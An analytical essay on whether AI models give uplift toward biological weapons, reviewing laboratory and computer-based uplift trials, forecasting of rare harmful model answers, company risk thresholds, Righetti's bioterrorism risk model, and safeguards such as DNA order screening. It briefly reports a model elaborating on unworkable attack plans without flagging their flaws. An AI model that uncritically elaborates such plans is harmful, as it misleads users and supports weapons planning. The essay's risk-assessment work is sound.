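Some of the failures came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task, which began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer.

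The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 of the 60 (55%) used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 (48%) also used a workable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly but 41% of the 29 who could have succeeded.

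If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, even if nobody's manual skill had improved. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. The reanalysis of this task also covers only the group with AI, so it can't show how their results compared with those of people without it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

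### Larger effects on paper

Computer-based trials have found larger effects than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them were given one longer task each, either with or without AI.

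Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

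AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets. People without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, a trial that supplies the approach can miss much of the help AI would give to someone who had to look for one. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and the models refused some requests, so this set is weaker evidence than the others.

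In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no experience of weapons or defence work. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make but already described in the scientific literature. Expert graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors each, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors.

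Both AI models had a success rate of zero if success means a protocol that would work. Counting errors showed an improvement that a pass-or-fail score would have missed. But an attacker needs to remove every error, and the average number of errors doesn't show how hard the last few are to remove. Even a protocol with no errors might fail in the laboratory.

### What small samples cannot rule out

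When success is rare, a few people can change a trial's result. If two more of the 77 people with AI in the laboratory trial had completed the core tasks, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, makes the same point about "one or two lucky participants".

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Fewer people succeeded than they had assumed, and they calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it with so few successes.

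*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a safety test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The test checks whether the participants are non-experts, whether the scenarios cover the relevant threats, and whether the AI model produces a statistically significant improvement in people's plans compared with public tools. As in any test that relies on statistical significance, a model could show no significant improvement because it gives little help or because too few people took part.

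Even a trial with no successes leaves a lot of room for risk. If nobody among n people succeeds, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 77 people this is 3.8%. If 1,000 people then made the same attempt, as many as 38 might succeed on average.

The unlikely avenues that cheap search could make worth trying may have a much lower chance of success than that. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the attacker's 5,020 avenues each had a 0.05% chance of working. A trial with 77 people would see no successes on such an avenue 96% of the time, and researchers would need about 6,000 people with no successes to rule out a rate that high. But the avenue would be well worth trying at $100 an attempt with a payoff of $1,000,000.

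### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

AI companies have a similar problem when they test the models themselves. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 requests will find none 99% of the time. A million requests would produce about ten dangerous answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. The researchers estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each request, instead of only recording whether it gave one. They could often calculate very small probabilities directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any given piece of text.

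They then looked at how the probability for the riskiest request grew as they tried more requests. If Q is that probability and n is the number of requests, they found that roughly

−log Q = A / n^b

where A and b are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a one in ten chance. The model may have given no harmful answers in the original test, but the probabilities from that test already showed that the risk was rising with the number of requests.

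Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 requests. For misuse requests, such as those asking for instructions to make dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred, but not to decide whether a risk of one in a thousand is acceptable.

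A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), uses similar statistics to estimate the chance that at least one new request will exceed a chosen risk limit.

These forecasts assume that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. If AI-driven search leads people to ask about new subjects, the test may not represent those requests. Jones and colleagues also considered only attackers who don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. The forecasts cover only the model's answers, which a person might still be unable to use.

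Researchers can't apply the method directly to uplift trials, because they can't calculate a person's chance of success the way they can for a model's answer. The closest equivalent is to record how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. Such records can show people getting closer to success before anyone succeeds, although the remaining steps may be harder than earlier ones.

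### When laboratory work is the bottleneck

One reply to these criticisms is that laboratory trials measure what matters most. When testing accounts for most of the cost of an avenue, cheaper ideas alone do little to increase the number of attempts. An attacker limited to a few attempts then depends mainly on the chance that each one works, and for that attacker a laboratory trial is better evidence than a high score on a written test. The difference between the results of Hong and colleagues and those of Zhang and colleagues supports this view, although the two trials used different tasks.

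Participants in the laboratory trial could retry each task as often as they liked, so its results also account for some repeated attempts. The 5.2% is a person's chance of succeeding within eight weeks, including after earlier failures. If AI helped people recover from mistakes faster, that would have counted as uplift.

The reply applies best to an attacker who has already chosen a known method and has a laboratory. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and its supplies, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous process, so a real novice would probably do worse. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many laboratory failures began with a bad choice at the computer, so better AI advice could raise the success rate even if manual skills stay the same. The reply is weaker for software, where an attacker can test thousands of attempts at little expense.

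Laboratory trials are also slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says this one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR argues that the cost is less of an obstacle than it seems, because well-known written biology tests have cost about $0.4 million to $2.9 million. It also argues that later trials could be quicker. Still, the participants used models from mid-2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, while companies now release new models every few months.

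Smaller trials can keep up better, but until recently few companies reported any. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, had reported one, with groups of eight to ten people. In a more recent assessment, Anthropic writes that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the trials are unlikely to change its conclusions.

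### Company thresholds for known and new threats

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both distinguish between helping people make existing weapons and helping them develop new ones. OpenAI calls its lower threshold High and its upper one Critical.

| Company | Threshold for known threats | Threshold for new threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background | The model replaces scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
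| OpenAI | High: the model gives meaningful help to people with a basic relevant background | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical in computer security.

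The companies also specify what to compare a model with. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to help beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold for new threats. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose 2% of people could complete a task with the old tools, 10% can with last year's model and 12% can with this year's. This year's model then gives a sixfold uplift over the old tools but only a 1.2-fold uplift over last year's model.

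The wording of a threshold matters too. Anthropic's earlier threshold for new threats was whether a model could "significantly help" capable attackers. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold, if read literally, because they made people more productive in general. In May, the company changed the threshold to whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a new weapon requires.

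The new wording is clearer, but it leaves out one effect of faster search. Suppose a team already has the specialist it needs, and AI lets it investigate ten designs in the time it used to spend on one. The team will now consider designs it would once have rejected as too unlikely to work. But the model might not cross the threshold, because it hasn't replaced the specialist.

The randomised laboratory trial and the tests on computers mostly concern the threshold for known threats. Anthropic's protocol trial does too, even though its participants were experts, because the virus was already in the literature. In each case the researchers chose the participants' goal.

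OpenAI ties each of its two levels to specific commitments, but AI Lab Watch points out that the framework gives no details of the tests for a model's capabilities. OpenAI has said that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that the assessments can't definitively predict misuse.

### Trials with new threats

Anthropic has run exercises on new threats, but they are small and often lack a comparison group working without AI. In April, it asked ten biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also saw the model elaborate on unworkable ideas without pointing out their problems.

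Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and five teams of three people. Every team settled on the same broad type of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. There were no teams without AI for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the model led them all to the same choice. The result fits the evidence that language models tend to suggest similar ideas.

A defensive exercise with the same model gave a more worrying result. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours.

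Anthropic concluded that AI had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to be sure. It repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, although the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. All the teams in both exercises had AI, so the scores don't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

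Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for new threats, partly because the model "rarely generates novel ideas" and is poor at judging which ideas are practical. Poor judgement is a serious handicap when every test is expensive, but it would matter less to an attacker who could test many ideas cheaply, as the search for software flaws shows.

### Recognising an unfamiliar threat

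A model might help someone recognise a dangerous idea even if it doesn't come up with the idea itself. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this with a threat that he and other scientists had identified but not yet described in public. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released it. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and two could use only the web.

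The people with AI averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on a related subject, graded the same way, scored 36. The difference between the groups means little because one had only two people, but most people who used the model clearly didn't learn of the danger from it. Its early answers often included a mistaken claim, which most participants accepted.

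Esvelt then questioned the same model while trying not to give away any answers, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model scored 5 under the same conditions. The larger model could reason correctly about the threat, but only with a user who knew which of its claims to challenge. In terms of search, the biologists wrongly lowered their estimate of p because of the model's claim that the avenue wouldn't work.

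Esvelt suggests that models may pass through four stages. At first a model can't reason correctly about a threat even when an expert who knows about it asks the questions. Later it can do so for that expert, then for an expert who doesn't know about the threat, and finally for someone with no training. A model might skip stages, or be at different stages for different threats.

The experiment covered one threat, and Esvelt may have unintentionally given the model hints. Esvelt's score can't be compared directly with the others, because the participants had a different amount of time and submitted their own answers instead of the model's summary. Both models are old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

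If the stages are real, however, companies could use them as an early warning. Experts who privately know about a threat could question each new model. If a model reasoned correctly about the threat, the company could add safeguards before less knowledgeable users got the same answers. This would require experts willing to discuss such threats in a secure setting, and it could cover only threats they already knew about.

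## Estimating biological risk when more attempts are made

An uplift trial gives only one of the numbers needed to estimate risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates all of them for one kind of attack, in which one to five people make a virus and start an epidemic. The estimate leaves out states, accidents and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so it covers only part of the total biological risk.

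Righetti multiplies six quantities to get the expected deaths per year:

people × share with the skill × share that gets past other obstacles × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

### The six quantities

The first quantity is the number of people who have a given level of education and could afford the equipment. Righetti scales up US statistics on degrees and wealth to estimate that, worldwide, this group includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. The true numbers could plausibly be two or three times higher or lower.

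The second is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. Righetti estimates this share at 20% for the biologists (90% range: 5% to 50%), 1% for the science graduates (0.1% to 4%) and roughly 0.1% for the others.

These shares depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who put in a month's work, only about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey of experts and forecasters, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist. If AI let people learn in half the time, these figures imply that about twice as many would succeed, even if nobody kept trying for longer.

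Skilled people can still fail to get materials, avoid notice or release the virus. Righetti estimates that about two-thirds of the skilled biologists and 26% of the other skilled people would get past these obstacles. The tables label these figures as the share "caught or stopped", but the text defines them as the share that succeeds, and only the text's definition reproduces the totals. The estimates are higher than for the general public because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable or determined.

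The attempt rate is especially hard to estimate. Righetti found about two past cases in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, or about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. For comparison, Americans have tried to kill their president at a rate of about 0.1 per million per year. Public records may miss most attempts. They show about eight US incidents involving one toxin this century, but some experts believed the true number was more than ten a year. Righetti settled on 0.3 attempts per million per year for biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others. For the first two groups, the range runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it.

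Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people, and gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing one (10% to 40%). Based mainly on the history of natural epidemics, Righetti estimates that the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people (100,000 to 10 million). That average depends heavily on how much weight an analyst gives to very rare disasters. Most of the estimates Righetti compared fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

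### From 0.15% to 1% a year

Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack is 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%), with 2,000 expected deaths per year (146 to 35,000). In the main AI scenario, a trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points, and expert judges find AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The estimates then rise to about a 1% annual chance of an epidemic (0.15% to 13%) and 14,000 expected deaths per year (1,200 to 305,000). The randomised laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no such increase in skill, although it was too small to rule one out.

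The table shows how many attempts this implies. The last two rows multiply Righetti's central estimates.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the skill, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share with the skill, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share that gets past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
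| Attempts per million capable people per year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Attempts by capable people per 1,000 years, baseline | 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Attempts by capable people per 1,000 years, with AI | 12 | 34 | 10 |

Righetti assumes that the share of people who get past the other obstacles stays the same, because two effects roughly cancel out: AI helps with planning, but the additional people who acquire the laboratory skill are less capable on average than those who could manage without AI.

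The table gives a total of about eight attempts per 1,000 years at baseline and 57 with AI. If a fifth of attempts cause an epidemic, the annual chance of one is 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's summary table gives 33% instead of 26% for the obstacles that graduates and others face, which would raise the chance with AI to 1.4%.

Righetti's own figure of 1.05% is the median of 100,000 simulation runs. Each run picks a random value for each quantity from its range and multiplies them. Multiplying the central estimates can give a different answer because many of the ranges are lopsided and some of the central estimates are closer to an average than to a median. For example, Righetti's estimate of skill among science graduates is 1%, but a typical lopsided distribution running from 0.1% to 4% has a median of about 0.6%.

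The death tolls also seem to be medians, although Righetti calls them expected deaths. A 1.05% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out to about 26,000 expected deaths a year, not 14,000. The average across the simulated runs would probably be higher still, because a few runs combine a high chance of attack with a very deadly epidemic. For anyone who accepts the ranges, 14,000 is therefore a low figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

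### Where cheaper search enters

The search argument affects the attempt rate most directly. Righetti doubled this rate for graduates and others, reasoning that more people might try if they knew that AI greatly improved their chances. No data show that the rate would double. If the rate stayed at the baseline, the chance of an epidemic with AI would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%, or 0.8% instead of 1.4% with the figures in the summary table. So nearly half of the increase over the baseline depends on the assumed doubling.

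The economics of search suggests the attempt rate could rise much further. Righetti contrasts a person who expects a year's work to have a 1% chance of success with one who expects three months' work to have a 20% chance. On average, the first person would need 100 years of work per success and the second 15 months. If the amount of work is what holds people back, an eightyfold reduction could bring in far more than twice as many. If the attempt rate for graduates and others rose tenfold instead of doubling, the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 5%.

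However, attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out, rather than because of cost. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. It quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who says that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, however cheap it is, lowering the cost will add few attempts. The low number of attacks by skilled people is good evidence that few have a motive, but weaker evidence about how those few would respond to a lower cost.

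The effects of greater skill and more attempts also multiply. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' chance of laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### A longer list of designs

In a second scenario, AI or other tools also help people discover new viruses that could cause epidemics. This is the closest Righetti comes to modelling a longer list of ways to attack. The chance that an attack causes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average number of deaths rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year (3,000 to 984,000).

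The original 20% combines three guesses: a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Attackers may differ in how well they choose, but they all share the first uncertainty. If no known design could cause an epidemic, a thousand attackers who used only known designs would all fail. New designs could remove that limit, so discovery matters more when many people are trying.

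Righetti assumes that discovery doesn't change the number of attempts. But someone who thought no known design was worth trying might try a new one that looked better, so the estimate for this scenario could be too low. It could also be too high, because designs that look promising may not work. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that drug-discovery software could, within hours, list thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, but they didn't make or test any of them.

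### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed a draft of the model and gave their own estimates.

| | Righetti | All reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Annual chance with AI laboratory and planning help | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI laboratory and planning help | 14,000 | 8,000 |

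The reviewers' range for deaths with AI was 550 to 250,000, so the gap between their median and Righetti's is small compared with the uncertainty. The gap is partly because the reviewers expected AI to give fewer people the necessary skill. Their median was 350,000 capable people, compared with Righetti's 981,000. In the scenario with new viruses, however, the reviewers' median of 68,000 deaths a year was higher than Righetti's.

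Three reviewers refused to raise the attempt rate at all, and one of them wrote that doing so "strikes me as too speculative". A fourth reviewer expected attempts to rise in every group, and perhaps most among science graduates. The result depends heavily on which view is right, and an uplift trial can't settle that.

The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before answering, which may have drawn their estimates towards the model's. Participants in an earlier survey had not seen that reasoning. On a similar question, their median estimates were about 0.3% without the AI help and 2% with it. These estimates were probably higher partly because they included laboratory accidents.

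### Which actors matter most

The table of attempts also shows that AI changes who is likely to be responsible. At baseline, biologists with doctorates make about three-quarters of the attempts, although they are a tiny minority of the population. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and science graduates make 60%.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found a similar pattern in a more abstract model. An attacker has to complete a chain of independent steps, and those with more resources and skill are more likely to complete each one. Weak actors outnumber powerful ones. When the chain is long, a powerful actor is probably responsible for any biological disaster that happens, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

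Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors who each have a 50% chance of completing each step of an attack, and one powerful actor with a 95% chance. If the attack has 12 steps, the expected number of successes is 0.24 for the weak actors combined and 0.54 for the powerful one. With six steps, the weak actors' total rises to 15.6, while the powerful actor's rises only to 0.74. A tool that removes steps therefore shifts most of the danger to people who previously had almost no chance of succeeding.

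One very hard step can reverse this. If the weak actors in the example had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing one of the six steps, their expected number of successes would fall to 0.003. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson recognised this possibility.

Specialists also disagree about whom to worry about. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated actors than about novices. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts who said the main threat from AI was that it made weapons easier for less-skilled actors and states to develop. In that survey, 70% believed AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years.

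### Is practical skill a strong barrier?

Practical laboratory skill, or *tacit knowledge*, is the most likely candidate for a very hard step. People learn it through experience and find it difficult to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that it is a serious obstacle to making weapons. She and others argue, in Righetti's summary, that published methods seldom work in a new laboratory without changes, that some skills need long practice, and that teams often don't write down or share what they have learned. Some scientists say that new students need months to carry out such procedures, even under supervision.

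In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy says that people have historically learned laboratory work almost through apprenticeship, like a trade, and that having a recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* similarly argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not by reading. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a myth that amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need.

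In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, took the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

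Many people already have basic skills in biology. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Ordinary people can therefore learn the skills, but most of these students had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the figures are weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret.

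The laboratory trial gives each side some support. More than half of the novices grew cells, but only about 6% completed all three core tasks. Separate skills may be fairly easy to learn while getting a whole sequence to work remains hard.

AI may also be able to supply some of the knowledge called tacit. In 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on a SecureBio test of laboratory troubleshooting. Jasper Götting, who helped develop the test, suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit because it takes them years of experience to hold so many separate facts in mind. But a correct answer to a written problem doesn't show that a beginner could describe the problem accurately or carry out the solution.

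In Righetti's model, this dispute makes little difference to the baseline risk. Moving graduates' chance of laboratory success from the bottom of its range to the top, with the other inputs at their central estimates, raises the annual chance of an epidemic only from about 0.13% to 0.26%, because biologists account for most of the attempts. The dispute matters much more to forecasts about AI. If practical skill is a strong barrier that AI can't lower, the scenario with 57 attempts per 1,000 years won't happen. If the barrier is weak or AI can lower it, the number of people willing to try and the difficulty of each physical attempt become more important.

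### Making each attempt costlier and easier to notice

Safeguards on physical work can raise that difficulty. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying and why. Transformer describes this as a critical physical checkpoint between designing a weapon and making one. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends screening all such orders and making reports compulsory when a customer fails the checks. It also recommends licensing sensitive laboratory equipment, so that buyers would need approval before a purchase and would have to register ownership and later transfers.

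These safeguards matter more as ideas get cheaper, because physical work then makes up more of the total cost. Suppose an attempt costs $9,000 for the idea and $1,000 for the physical work. A safeguard that adds $1,000 raises the total by 10%, from $10,000 to $11,000. If AI cuts the cost of the idea to $90, the same safeguard raises the total by 92%, from $1,090 to $2,090. The break-even probability rises by the same percentage, so the safeguard rules out many more of the approaches that cheap ideas would otherwise make worth trying.

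The extra cost is also highest for avenues that are unlikely to work. An attacker who keeps trying avenues with a 0.5% chance of success needs 200 attempts on average, so a safeguard that adds $1,000 per attempt adds $200,000 to the cost of one success. For avenues with a 20% chance, it adds only $5,000. More attempts also give people more chances to notice the attacker.

Safeguards can reduce both the share of attackers who succeed and the number who think an attack is worth trying. If safeguards halved both for every group, the chance of an epidemic in Righetti's main AI scenario would fall from 1.1% a year to about 0.3%.

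Other safeguards work after a release. The Belfer Center recommends monitoring wastewater and air for unusual biological material, and preparing to manufacture vaccines quickly. Both could make an outbreak less likely to become an epidemic and reduce the number of people it kills, even if nobody had thought to look for that virus.
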